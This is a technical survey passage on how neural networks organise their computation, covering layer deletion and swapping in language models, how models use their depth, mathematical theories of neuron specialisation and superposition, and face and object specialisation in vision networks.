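### Deleting and swapping layers in language models

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, which have between 124 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In a separate test, they swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy, measured as the share of tokens whose top prediction stayed the same.

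The first layer was the exception, as deleting or moving it was catastrophic in every model and left the predictions spread over many words. Swapping the last two layers was similarly harmful in some models but not in GPT-2. In the middle, swapping two layers did less damage than deleting one, so the order of some operations seems to matter less than whether they happen. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports an even stronger contrast, in which deleting any layer except the first barely raised perplexity.

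Two layers may do different things even if swapping them does no harm. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) distinguishes exchanging two layers, so that both still run, from replacing one with a copy of the other, which removes the replaced layer's contribution. In every model tested, exchange was no more disruptive than replacement, and the gap in disruption grew during the training of two Pythia models. This is consistent with layers making different contributions that can be made in either order.

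How easily one layer can replace its neighbour varies greatly between models. In GPT-2 Medium, replacement changed the predictions by less than 0.10 (KL divergence) for 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs. For the remaining pair, the first two layers, the change was 2.60. In Qwen3-8B, the average over 32 neighbouring pairs was 1.13. The two tests used different prompts and numerical precision, but these are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. Layers in newer models may therefore be less alike than Lad and colleagues' main deletion experiments suggest, since those experiments used older and smaller models.

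### Four proposed stages

From these experiments and a wider set of 16 models, Lad and colleagues proposed that language models work in four stages:

| Stage | Proposed job | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation (first layers) | Combine tokens that belong to one word or name | Attention focuses on nearby tokens, and some heads link the parts of a long word |
| Feature engineering (up to about the middle) | Build features of meaning | Probes for the meaning of a word in context are most accurate around the middle |
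| Prediction ensembling (from about the middle) | Turn features into candidates for the next token | Prediction neurons become common and peak at about 85% of the depth |
| Residual sharpening (last layers) | Rule out unlikely candidates | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons |

Part of the evidence for the last two stages comes from the weights. Lad and colleagues multiplied each neuron's outgoing weights by the weights of the model's output stage to find the neuron's direct effect on every token's score. A prediction neuron strongly raises the scores of a few tokens and hardly affects the rest, while a suppression neuron lowers the scores of a few. The researchers also ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating a block in the second half of a model made the model's predictions more confident, as expected if these layers sharpen them.

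The deletions provide little evidence of what each stage does, because deleting the first layer damaged prediction in general and deleting a middle layer did little damage of any kind. The descriptions of the stages instead rely on probes, attention patterns and types of neuron. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are approximate and that one layer may take part in several stages.

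In one earlier report the damage was more selective. Researchers removed half of a model's layers with little effect on a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but this harmed its mathematics. Mathematics could need more successive steps, or the difference could reflect the length of the answers. If the reduced model has a 99% chance of producing each token of a worked solution without a serious error, it has only a 37% chance of producing a 100-token solution without one. A fair comparison would use mathematics problems with single-token answers.

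### Whether later layers build on earlier ones

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, asked whether deep models use their extra layers for new computations or spread the same work over more steps. (Csordás also co-wrote the study of trained masks.) Most of their experiments used Llama 3.1 70B and ten school mathematics problems. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what each later layer added:

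change = ‖c_l − c′_l‖ / ‖c_l‖

where c_l is the normal contribution of layer l, c′_l is its contribution when an earlier layer is missing, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. They recorded the largest change over all tokens and problems, so that they would not miss a dependence that occurs only occasionally.

Skipping a layer in the first half strongly affected later layers. Skipping one in the second half affected them much less, although it still mattered for predicting the next token. The researchers then skipped layers only for the earlier tokens of a text and measured the effect on the later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect on these tokens, apart from a few layers near the top. The researchers concluded that the first half gathers and combines information, while the second half mostly refines the current prediction without producing intermediate results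 for other tokens to use.

The architecture makes some decline unavoidable. A later token can read what layer 60 added to an earlier one only through attention in layer 61 or above, so the higher a layer is, the fewer opportunities later layers have to use its output. This would produce a gradual decline, but the researchers found a sharp change near the middle. The relative size of the layers' contributions also dropped there, and layers went from mostly erasing parts of the running sum to mostly strengthening what it already contained. These measures aren't fully independent, since a layer that adds less will usually affect later layers less.

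Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of the small model corresponded roughly to the middle of the large one. This pattern supports the view that the larger model takes smaller steps, because if it had used its extra layers for a new kind of processing at the end, its last layers should have had no good match. However, a good match shows only that two layers hold similar information, not that the models computed it in the same way.

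### Whether harder problems use more layers

If a model solves a problem in successive steps, a problem with more steps should involve later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. The score did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise found no clear difference in the depth used for everyday language questions, school mathematics and competition mathematics. Training models to write out long chains of reasoning didn't make them use more of their depth either.

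In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) partly disagree. They gave the model short family stories, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", and asked it to name Elizabeth's relationship to Michael. They varied the difficulty by using chains of 2 to 10 family links. Every answer was a single token, so they avoided averaging over the easy and hard parts of a long answer. They used the model's output stage to read off an answer at each layer.

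In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the correct answer began to emerge several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Long chains also have lower final accuracy, which could make accuracy appear to start rising later than it does. However, the smaller models also differed in accuracy between short and long chains, and in most of them accuracy began to rise at the same layer for both.

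The same architecture can learn to use its depth differently. When Curth and colleagues trained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the family stories, harder problems clearly needed more layers, especially in larger models. These models lost their general language ability and did poorly on chains longer than those in training. When the researchers made only restricted changes to the attention weights, the models kept their language ability and coped with longer chains, but the answers to easy problems did not emerge in earlier layers. Small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics also used more depth for later steps, but a Llama model that they trained further did not do so on most examples.

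So transformers do not have to use depth in a fixed way. Whether they do seems to depend partly on what the model has to learn, since a model that predicts all kinds of text has to keep its layers useful for every kind.

### How sensitivity to deletion changes during training

Deletion studies usually examine only the finished model. In *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026) tested five language models at five points in training. They skipped one layer at a time, excluding the first and last layers from the test, and ranked the layers by how often skipping each one changed the model's top prediction. The rankings from about 10% of the way through training had a median correlation of 0.675 with the final rankings, so the order by depth appeared early and largely persisted.

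The size of the effects did change. In OLMo-2 7B, skipping a layer changed 14.6% of predictions on general text early in training and 13.1% at the end, while in the 1B version the share rose from 24.3% to 26.7%. The researchers tested three models on general text, mathematics and code, and found that each layer's sensitivity changed in similar ways across the three domains (median correlation 0.954). This fits Han and colleagues' finding that different domains mostly rely on the same layers.

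If skipping a layer has a larger effect later in training, this does not necessarily mean that the layers after it have come to depend on it more. In six training runs of Pythia-160M, skipping a layer changed 29.0% of predictions early in training and 36.9% at the end. Over the same period, the layers' contributions grew from 39% to 59% of the size of the running sum. When Tao and colleagues removed equally large amounts at both points, the effect on the output was slightly smaller at the end of training. The effect of deleting a layer depends on both how much the layer adds and how strongly the rest of the network responds, and a single test cannot separate the two.

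### Stages or gradual change

These results could mean either that models have distinct stages, each made up of largely interchangeable layers, or that processing changes gradually and the boundaries between stages are only convenient labels. On either reading, a model should be able to lose one middle layer and still work.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* provides evidence for gradual change. In Pythia models, the first and last layers greatly changed the direction of the activations, while the middle layers each changed it by a similar small amount. This amount was smaller in deeper models. The paper suggests that many layers estimate the same correction and that their errors partly cancel. If ℓ layers each contribute a share 1/ℓ with independent errors, the total error shrinks as 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so this part of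 the loss falls as 1/ℓ. A fit to about 200 language models gave an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, close to the predicted 1. However, other mechanisms could give the same exponent, and layers that make changes of equal size may do different jobs.

According to the paper, layers could still form groups with different functions, with averaging inside each group. In one example, restoring activations in Pythia-12b revealed an earlier group of layers that retrieved information about the Space Needle and a later group that extracted "Seattle".

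Other examples have sharper boundaries. *MicroLens* (2026) used a prompt with the answer "Moscow" and replaced the activation at the word "Russia" with one from a matching prompt about Japan. Doing this at any layer up to 21 changed the answer to "Tokyo", but doing it from layer 22 onward had no effect because the information had already passed to later tokens. This boundary applies to one piece of information in one prompt, so it does not show that all the layers below 22 share a function.

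Researchers could test whether a network has distinct stages or changes gradually with depth by swapping pairs of layers that are equally far apart, some within a proposed stage and others across its boundary. Damage should jump when swaps cross the boundary if the stages are distinct, but depend smoothly on distance if the change is gradual. The researchers would have to fix the boundary beforehand, for instance from the types of neuron in each layer, and allow for how much each layer adds.

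Garcia's replacement tests on GPT-2 Medium come close to this. Among layers 4 to 8, counting from 0, the best neighbouring pair had a KL divergence of 0.036, and pairs three layers apart were only slightly higher, at 0.042 to 0.043. Similarity declined gradually across layers 3 to 12, while every pair that included the first or last layer had a divergence above 2.0. In this model, at least, the first and last layers are distinct, and change across the middle layers looks more gradual. The strongest evidence for a boundary in the middle is the sharp transition that Csordás and colleagues found halfway up Llama 3.1 70B. Swapping layers across that transition would be a good test.

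### Similar functions in different weights

Deleting a layer removes all its weights at once, so the damage shows that the layer matters, but not which of its weights matter or whether they form clusters. How far weights move during training is also a poor guide to their importance, since Zhang, Bengio and Singer could undo large changes with little effect on performance.

Even if two layers have similar activations, removing one may harm the model. Garcia compared a standard measure of activation similarity with the exchange test as ways to choose a layer to remove from Qwen3-8B. Removing the layer chosen by activation similarity raised perplexity by 9.6%, compared with 2.5% for the layer chosen by the exchange test.

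Two layers can have very different weights and still be able to stand in for each other. Garcia found that averaging the weights of two layers could be far more harmful than swapping them. This is likely because a layer's neurons can be reordered without changing what the layer does. Suppose neuron 1 detects plurals and neuron 2 detects names in one layer, and the reverse is true in another. The two layers can do the same work, but averaging their weights gives two neurons that each respond to a mixture of plurals and names.

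This mismatch is less of a problem between two versions of the same model, because further training starts from the existing weights and the neurons probably keep their positions. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) swapped blocks of layers between language models and versions of them trained further on example answers. Swapping early or late blocks reduced performance, while swapping middle blocks did little harm and occasionally improved performance slightly.

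## Mathematical accounts of when networks specialise

Ablating, swapping or resetting parts of a trained network shows how it is organised, but not why training organised it that way. Several theories try to explain why, using networks simple enough for researchers to calculate what gradient descent will do. Their predictions differ on whether neurons should separate by function, mostly because they assume different tasks and constraints.

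### How a deep linear network learns

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied a network with one hidden layer and no activation function. Its output is W₂W₁x, so it can only compute what a single layer of weights could. Its learning is still complicated, because the gradient for each layer depends on the other layer's weights.

The data enter the calculation as a table of correlations between inputs and outputs. Singular value decomposition, which Voss and colleagues applied to weights, splits this table into patterns. Each pattern links a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs with a certain strength, s. The network has a weight p from the input pattern into the hidden layer and a weight q from there to the output pattern, and gradient descent changes them as follows:

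dp/dt = q(s − pq)/τ and dq/dt = p(s − pq)/τ

Here τ sets the time scale and is larger when the learning rate is lower. If p and q start out equal, they stay equal, and their product a, the strength with which the network reproduces the pattern, follows

da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ

Learning is slow at first because a is small, and it stops when a reaches s. The time from a starting value a₀ to half strength is

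t = τ/(2s) × ln((s − a₀)/a₀)

With a₀ = 0.001, a pattern of strength 3 takes τ/6 × ln 2,999 ≈ 1.33τ to be half learned, while a pattern of strength 1 takes τ/2 × ln 999 ≈ 3.45τ. At 1.33τ, the weak pattern has reached only 1.4% of its full strength. The network therefore learns strong patterns first, in fairly sudden steps.

The network learns patterns in this order only if it has a hidden layer and the patterns differ in strength. Without a hidden layer, the equation would be da/dt = (s − a)/τ, and every pattern that starts from zero would reach half strength after 0.69τ, whatever its strength.

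The strong patterns are often the broad ones. Suppose a network has to learn seven properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own. The patterns are:

| Pattern | Strength | Time to half strength |
|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 1.49τ |
| Animals versus plants | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 2.15τ |
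| Canary versus salmon | 1 | 3.45τ |
| Oak versus rose | 1 | 3.45τ |

The exact solution requires uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and small starting weights that keep the patterns separate. In simulations, linear networks that started from ordinary small random weights came close to the predicted curves, as did tanh networks on the same task. Saxe and colleagues caution that the match for nonlinear networks probably depends on the problem.

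Both layers of weights in this network acquire each pattern together, so the order in which the network learns patterns doesn't place broad ones in one layer and narrow ones in another. Each pattern has its own direction in the hidden layer, but rotating all the directions together leaves the output unchanged. One pattern can therefore involve every neuron, so the theory doesn't give neurons separate functions either. The number of hidden neurons does limit how many patterns the network can learn. With only two, it would learn the first two patterns in the table and never distinguish a canary from a salmon.

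### Why sharing can win the race

In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) added gates that switch parts of a linear network on or off for each input. They set the gates themselves. A ReLU neuron works similarly, passing on either its whole sum or nothing.

Their main example has M groups of inputs and M groups of outputs. The network has to apply the same mapping from whichever input group is active to whichever output group the task specifies, giving M² possible routes. It could give every route its own hidden pathway or send P routes through a shared one. For the same weights and the same remaining error, the hidden weights learn at a speed proportional to P, and the input and output weights at a speed proportional to √P. With M = 10, sending all 100 routes through one pathway makes the hidden weights learn 100 times as fast as they would with a separate pathway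 for each route, and the input and output weights ten times as fast.

Shared weights learn faster because more examples contribute to their gradients. If a network has both shared and separate pathways, the shared ones reduce the error first and leave little error for the separate ones to learn from. Brokman and Gilboa's idle branches stopped learning for the same reason.

The advantage of sharing grows with the number of routes in training. When Saxe and colleagues trained the network on only some of the routes, it reliably learned the shared solution once they included about 40%, and it then also handled untrained routes. They found roughly the same threshold with altered versions of CIFAR-10 (1,600 routes) and of handwritten digits (10,000 routes). Large starting weights removed the effect: the network still learned its training routes, but each input group kept its own largely random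 representation, and the network failed on untrained routes.

The double addition experiment of Csordás and colleagues may still fit this theory, even though their networks learned the same operation twice. Each pair of numbers led only to its own output, so sharing hidden weights between the two additions would have let those weights serve two routes instead of one, but would not have given the input and output weights any more routes to learn from. The difficulty of bringing both pairs into the same format could easily have outweighed this small advantage.

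*Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to ReLU networks, which learn their own gates. Given an object and one of three contexts, the network had to output the properties that the object has in every context, plus those that apply only in the current one. In the trained network, some neurons were active in all three contexts, and the rest formed three groups that were each active in two. No neurons were specific to one context, although a separate group for each would have been tidier. The groups active in two contexts also produced wrong outputs, which other groups cancelled out. With four or five contexts, each group was active in all but one.

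A group of neurons that is active in more contexts learns from more examples, which strengthens the patterns in its input and so speeds up its learning. When Jarvis and colleagues built a gated network with one pathway per context, it learned more slowly than the ReLU network. Adding a second hidden layer to the ReLU network did not produce context-specific neurons, and the whole first layer then served every context. These were small networks on one artificial task, but they show that training on several tasks doesn't have to produce a separate group of neurons for each. Ablation could also make such a network look specialised, because disabling a group that is active in two of the three contexts would harm those two and spare the third.

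The starting weights can also decide the race. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, analysed two hidden neurons that could both learn the same pattern. The speed of each depends on

k = √(4s² + λ²)

where λ is the neuron's squared outgoing weight minus the sum of its squared incoming weights. This imbalance stays constant during training. For s = 1, raising λ from 0 to 2 raises k from 2 to about 2.83. If one neuron has a much larger imbalance than the other, it learns the whole pattern before the other has begun. If the two are similar, they share it.

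Specialisation here means that one neuron does a job alone, not that different neurons do different jobs. By choosing the starting weights, the researchers trained a ReLU network that specialised and a network with an S-shaped activation function that did not, the reverse of an earlier finding. The gap that Saha and colleagues found between tanh and softplus networks might therefore also depend on the starting weights.

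### When built-in modules specialise

If gradient descent tends to share parts of the network between functions, designers can try to force a separation by dividing the network in advance. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) calculates when this works. One simple case has eight objects, each with three two-way features, such as large or small, and a unique label. Some outputs depend on a single feature, while others are unique to one object.

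A network generalises best if it predicts the feature-based outputs from the features alone. It then has to learn a mapping with three independent directions instead of eight, and a random sample of four objects is enough to determine it in 91% of cases.

A dense linear network never completely separated the two kinds of information for any dataset of this type. The relevant feature and the label both predict the right output during training, so gradient descent uses both. With eight objects, each with one equally strong label, the trained network takes 8/9 of a feature-based answer from the feature and 1/9 from the label. The criterion for specialisation is strict, since any contribution from the label counts as failure. With ten features and all 1,024 possible objects, the label would contribute less than 0.1%, so a network can fail the criterion even when the separation is nearly complete.

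The separation was complete only when both the hidden layers and the inputs were divided by kind of output. When only the hidden layers were divided, the layer for feature-based outputs could still receive the labels as input. Even one label in the wrong part of the input would bring back some mixing. The designer therefore has to know beforehand how the data is divided and match the architecture to that division.

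The researchers also tested a convolutional network on images of three handwritten digits, which together form a number from 0 to 999. The network had 30 outputs for the individual digits and 1,000 for the full number. With shared layers, the error on individual digits could not fall fully until the error on full numbers was low, and neither skill transferred well to new images. With two separate sets of convolutional layers, the half that identified individual digits had almost no error on new images. Both halves received the complete image, so the experiment supports separating the hidden layers but does not test whether the inputs must also be separate.

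### The range condition

Separation can also arise without built-in divisions if activity is penalised. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) examines how neurons can encode several variables with the smallest combined penalty on activations and weights. The network is linear, has more neurons than variables, must reproduce the variables exactly and can't have negative activations. In ordinary networks, ReLU and weight decay are rough equivalents of the non-negativity constraint and the weight penalty, but there is usually no penalty on activity.

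To keep its activation from falling below zero, a neuron needs a bias that offsets its lowest input, and a larger bias means more activity. Suppose separate neurons for two uncorrelated variables would need biases b₁ and b₂. If both variables can be at their lowest at the same time, a neuron that adds them needs a bias of b₁ + b₂. Since (b₁ + b₂)² is greater than b₁² + b₂², separate neurons have lower total squared activity. If the two lowest values never occur together, the mixed neuron needs a smaller bias, and mixing may result in lower total squared activity.

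Take two variables, x and y, that each range from −1 to 1. A separate code uses the activations x + 1 and y + 1. A mixed code uses (x + y + c)/√2 and (x − y + c)/√2, where c is the smallest constant that prevents negative values. Dividing by √2 makes the total cost of the weights the same in both codes, so only the average squared activity differs:

| Equally common values of (x, y) | c | Cost of separate code | Cost of mixed code |
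|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 1 | 3 | 2 |

In both rows, the variables are uncorrelated and each has the same range. Only the first row includes the corners, where both variables are extreme at once.

Dorrell and colleagues proved an exact condition. First subtract each variable's average and, if necessary, flip its sign so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. For two variables, the cheapest code is then separate if every pair of non-zero weights w₁ and w₂ satisfies

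(min(w₁x + w₂y))² + 2w₁w₂⟨xy⟩ > (w₁ min x)² + (w₂ min y)²

where ⟨xy⟩ is the average of x times y. If some pair of weights breaks the inequality, the cheapest code is at least partly mixed. With both weights equal to 1, the left side is 4 in the first row of the table and 1 in the second, while the right side is 2 in both.

The variables don't have to be independent for the best code to keep them separate. If (1, 1) and (−1, −1) together made up 80% of the examples in the first row, ⟨xy⟩ would be 0.6. With weights of 1 and −1, the left side would be 4 − 1.2 = 2.8, still more than 2. The best code remains separate as long as all four corners occur. But removing a single example at a corner can switch the best code from separate to mixed.

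The same reasoning applies to recurrent networks that generate two waves. If one wave has exactly twice the frequency of the other and both peak together, the fast wave is at its highest whenever the slow one is at its lowest. The two are therefore never at their lowest together, and the best network mixes them. If the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the waves eventually come close to every combination of values, and the best network separates them.

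A test of the idea in a nonlinear network used images with one lit pixel. The network had to output the region containing the pixel and the pixel's position within that region. With a ReLU and penalties on activity and weights, the hidden neurons separated the two answers. Removing corner combinations from the data made the neurons mix the answers, but removing the combinations along the diagonal did not. Without the constraints, the neurons did not separate the answers even when the answers were independent.

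The theory depends on constraints, and the language models that Han and colleagues studied had no penalty on active neurons in their training loss, so the range condition does not directly account for those models' separate domains. Because the theory requires exact reproduction, very rare examples also affect the condition as much as common ones. When small errors were allowed, the network ignored combinations with very low probability.

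### The interference argument

Han and colleagues offer an explanation that needs no cost of activity. They use the example of predicting a word near the end of a detective novel, which can require logic, an understanding of motives and a sense of where a bullet could have travelled. Their argument has four steps:

1. Predicting text requires several kinds of computation, often at the same time.
2. Computations that share neurons interfere with each other. During processing, their signals mix and become hard to tell apart. During learning, a change that improves one computation can damage another.
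3. Separate groups of neurons avoid both problems.
4. Training therefore separates the computations.

The second step holds only for some combinations of tasks. Suppose two tasks share a weight whose value is 0. If one task needs it to be 1 and the other needs −1, each update for one task undoes progress on the other. If both need 1, each update helps both, and sharing speeds up learning, as in the neural race. The argument therefore requires evidence that learning language and learning physical reasoning, for example, push shared weights in opposite directions. Damage during learning is also most serious when a network learns one task after another, whereas language models usually train on many kinds of text at once.

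*A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* offers some support for the third step by comparing networks that learn two tasks in sequence. In networks with specialised neurons, forgetting was worst when the tasks were moderately similar and less severe when they were very different. Specialisation also improved a standard method for preventing forgetting by protecting the weights that matter for the first task.

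The weakest inference is from the third step to the fourth, because gradient descent doesn't necessarily find a useful arrangement. Mixed signals can raise the loss by making predictions worse, so gradient descent can reduce them, but the loss does not directly measure slow learning. In the three-digit experiment, sharing layers hurt generalisation, yet training did not remove the interference. In the experiment with three contexts, the fastest solution was a mixed one. Han and colleagues present interference as an interpretation of their results and did not test it.

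### Superposition

Sharing neurons can also be cheap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress five features into two hidden dimensions and then reconstruct them:

reconstruction = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

Here f is the vector of feature values, W is the weight matrix and b is the bias vector. The off-diagonal entries of WᵀW measure how much each feature interferes with the others. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes this interference as the distortion that comes with increased capacity.

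The number of features the network stored depended on how often they were present. When they were common, the network stored the two most important ones and did not store the rest, much like a linear network with two hidden neurons. When each feature was absent from 80% of the examples, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

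When the directions for five features form a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If the directions have length 1 and only one feature is present, with value 1, the signal is cos 72° ≈ 0.31 for each neighbour and about −0.81 for each of the other two features. A bias of −0.31 followed by a ReLU sets these four false signals to zero, and slightly longer directions restore the true signal to 1. Errors occur only when several features are present together. If the features are independent, two or more are present together in 8% of examples when each appears in 10% of them, and in 81% when each appears in half.

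If two independent features are each present with probability p, storing one of them helps in a fraction p of examples, but the two interfere with each other in only a fraction p². At p = 0.01, storing the feature helps in one example in 100, and the two interfere in one in 10,000.

Interference therefore favours separate neurons for computations that often run together and shared neurons for features that rarely occur together. This might explain why language, which nearly every text requires, was the most clearly separate domain in Han and colleagues' study. It does less to explain why formal and social reasoning, which presumably occur together less often, also shared few of their top neurons.

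Superposition and groups of specialised neurons can coexist. For example, one group could store hundreds of overlapping language features but no arithmetic features. Elhage and colleagues also note that an activation function acts on each neuron separately, which somewhat encourages features to line up with single neurons instead of mixing. The residual stream of a transformer lacks this pressure and has no preferred directions. The researchers caution that it is very unclear how far their results from toy models apply to real networks.

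The range condition in Dorrell and colleagues' theorem applies to networks with more neurons than variables, so each variable can always have its own neuron. Superposition becomes necessary when a network stores more features than it has neurons. Whether a network separates its functions may therefore depend on how many features its task requires relative to its size.

### Arguments from selection

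In some arguments, training is a form of selection, like evolution. If a task consists of independent parts, finding the weights for each part separately should be much easier than finding the whole network at once. For example, six weights with ten possible values each have 1,000,000 combinations, but searching two groups of three weights separately covers only 2,000 in total. Training might then favour separate parts because it finds them sooner.

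The objection is that the optimiser never trains the parts separately. It receives one loss for the whole network, so a part that works perfectly can look bad because another part fails. The equations for the deep linear network show how this happens. Let p and q be two parts whose product should be 1. If p already has its intended value of 1 but q is −0.5, then

dp/dt = q(1 − pq)/τ = −0.5 × 1.5/τ = −0.75/τ

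and gradient descent moves p away from 1. The objection is weaker when each part has its own output and the loss adds up their errors. If the parts share no weights, each one's gradient then depends only on its own error. But that assumes the separation that the argument is meant to explain.

Biologists have proposed another kind of selection, called modularly varying goals. Temperature can change while the terrain stays the same, so an organism with a separate system for regulating heat can adapt by altering only that system. Repeated changes of this kind would favour organisms, or networks, with separate parts. It is difficult to define which changes count, because a network that needs only 10% of its weights for any task could switch between two completely unrelated tasks by changing that 10%. Ordinary training also has a fixed loss function, so variety in the data would have to take the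 place of changing goals.

Network size may also affect specialisation, because the number of possible interactions between weights grows roughly with the square of the number of weights. This makes it harder to adjust one weight without upsetting others. If training offsets this by making most interactions negligible, larger networks should be more clearly divided. Consistent with this, Han and colleagues found that the much smaller GPT-2 separated only language from the other domains, unlike their six large models. But GPT-2 also failed at the reasoning tasks, so the comparison can't show that size was the cause.

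### Where each theory places the cause

| Theory | Main cause | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Deep linear learning | Data: stronger patterns come first | A hidden layer and small starting weights |
| Neural race | Optimisation: shared pathways learn faster | Tasks with a common structure and small starting weights |
| Unequal starting weights | Optimisation: one neuron finishes before another begins | A large enough imbalance |
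| Specialisation of built-in modules | Constraints: the architecture blocks mixing | Data with a matching division |
| Range condition | Data and constraints together | More neurons than variables |
| Interference | Optimisation: training avoids conflicts | Tasks that conflict and occur together |
| Superposition | Data and constraints together: rare features, few neurons | A nonlinear activation function |
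| Modularly varying goals | Data: goals change one part at a time | A suitable form of selection |

Experiments that vary how often two demands occur together could distinguish some of these causes. Under the range condition, separation depends mainly on whether the extreme combinations occur at all, provided they are common enough to affect what the network learns. If interference is the cause, separation should increase steadily as the combinations become more common.

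## Experiments that change the data or the task

If the data or the task causes a network's organisation, changing what the network learns should change that organisation, even when the architecture and training procedure stay the same. The evidence so far is mixed. AlexNet's colour division remained when photographs of scenes replaced ImageNet as the training data, but dense networks differed more from their shuffled copies when the task required processing the two halves of an image separately.

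These experiments are hard to interpret because changing the data usually alters several things at once. Removing all photographs of people from a dataset changes the kinds of images the network trains on, the number of examples and the distinctions the loss rewards. Replacing the labels while keeping the photographs changes only the distinctions. The most informative studies separate these effects, and many of them use faces because the human brain has regions that respond mainly to faces.

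### Faces and objects in one network

One explanation for the brain's face regions is that recognising faces and recognising objects require different features, so a system that does both well ends up with separate parts. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*. Networks trained on objects did poorly on faces, and networks trained on faces did poorly on objects. The researchers then trained one network on both tasks, with nothing in its design to keep them apart. They ranked its neurons by importance for each task, and ablating the top-ranked ones showed that the network had separated into one system for faces and another for objects.

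Other visual categories also separated to varying degrees, so separation is neither unique to faces nor all-or-nothing. The poor transfer between the tasks may explain why shared pathways did not win the neural race, since sharing gives no advantage when features learned for one task are of little use for the other. The result describes what the neurons do and does not show whether they form clusters in the weights.

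*A tale of two lexica* (Avcu, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) also kept the architecture fixed and changed the task, training three LSTMs on the same spoken words. One learned to map the sound of a word to its pronunciation, one to its meaning, and one to both. The first two developed different internal features, each useful for its own kind of classification and poor for the other. Since the words and the architecture were the same, the difference must come from what the networks had to produce. The LSTM trained on both tasks developed less useful features than the specialised ones. Avcu and colleagues tested its hidden layer only as a whole, so they could not tell whether different neurons served each task, as they did in the face and object network.

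Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, came closest to separating the effects of images from those of labels. They trained five networks with the same architecture, VGG16, and drew all the images from one collection of faces and objects. Some networks learned to tell individual people or kinds of object apart, while others learned only to detect that an image showed a face or an object. They then compared each network with MEG recordings of 22 people looking at 96 pictures: real faces, objects that look like faces, and similar objects that don't.

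| Training task | Images seen | Peak correlation with brain activity |
|---|---|---|
| Identify people and categorise objects | Faces and objects | 0.13 |
| Categorise objects and detect faces | Faces and objects | 0.13 |
| Categorise objects | Objects | 0.14 |
| Identify people and detect objects | Faces and objects | 0.07 |
| Identify people | Faces | 0.08 |

Three of the networks saw both faces and objects, yet their correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.13. Seeing objects made a difference only when the network had to tell them apart and could not give them all the same label. The test somewhat favours networks trained on objects, since two-thirds of the pictures showed objects. It also measures similarity to the brain, not separation between neurons. In a further test, only the network that identified people and categorised objects relied on face-like features, such as eyes, when it mistook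 an object for a face.

### Specialised neurons without labels

A network can also learn to make distinctions without any labels. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, trained AlexNet on ImageNet photographs with a method called Barlow Twins. The method makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping it in different ways, and trains the network to give both copies the same output while keeping the different parts of the output as independent as possible. At no point does it use the photograph's category. The researchers then looked for specialised neurons:

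1. Show the network the pictures that neuroscientists use to locate brain regions for faces, bodies, scenes and written words. In each layer, select the neurons that respond reliably more to one kind of picture than to the others.
2. Freeze the network and train a simple classifier to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet categories from a late layer. This step uses labels, but only to measure what the network can recognise.
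3. Set all the face-selective neurons to zero, in every layer, and record how much accuracy changes for each category. Repeat this for the other three groups.

The network had neurons selective for each of the four kinds of picture. Both the share of selective neurons and the strength of their selectivity rose with depth, so this sign of a hierarchy doesn't require labels either.

Ablating the face-selective neurons lowered top-five accuracy (how often the right category was among the classifier's five best guesses) by an average of 53.2 percentage points on the ten categories it affected most. Ablating the scene-selective neurons raised accuracy on the same categories by 2.4 points. Prince and colleagues chose the ten categories with one set of images and measured the damage with another, so they did not simply pick the largest random fluctuations. Across all 1,000 categories, the damage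 from ablating one group was almost unrelated to the damage from ablating another (average correlation 0.02).

Part of this pattern is almost automatic. A ReLU neuron that doesn't respond to a photograph already has an activation of zero, so setting it to zero changes nothing for that photograph. Ablation can therefore only harm performance on images that activate the ablated neurons, and the researchers found that the more a category activated a group, the more ablating that group harmed performance on it (average correlation −0.57). The size of the damage is more informative, because redundant neurons could have made up for the loss and apparently did not. When the researchers ablated random groups of the same size, the damage varied little between categories.

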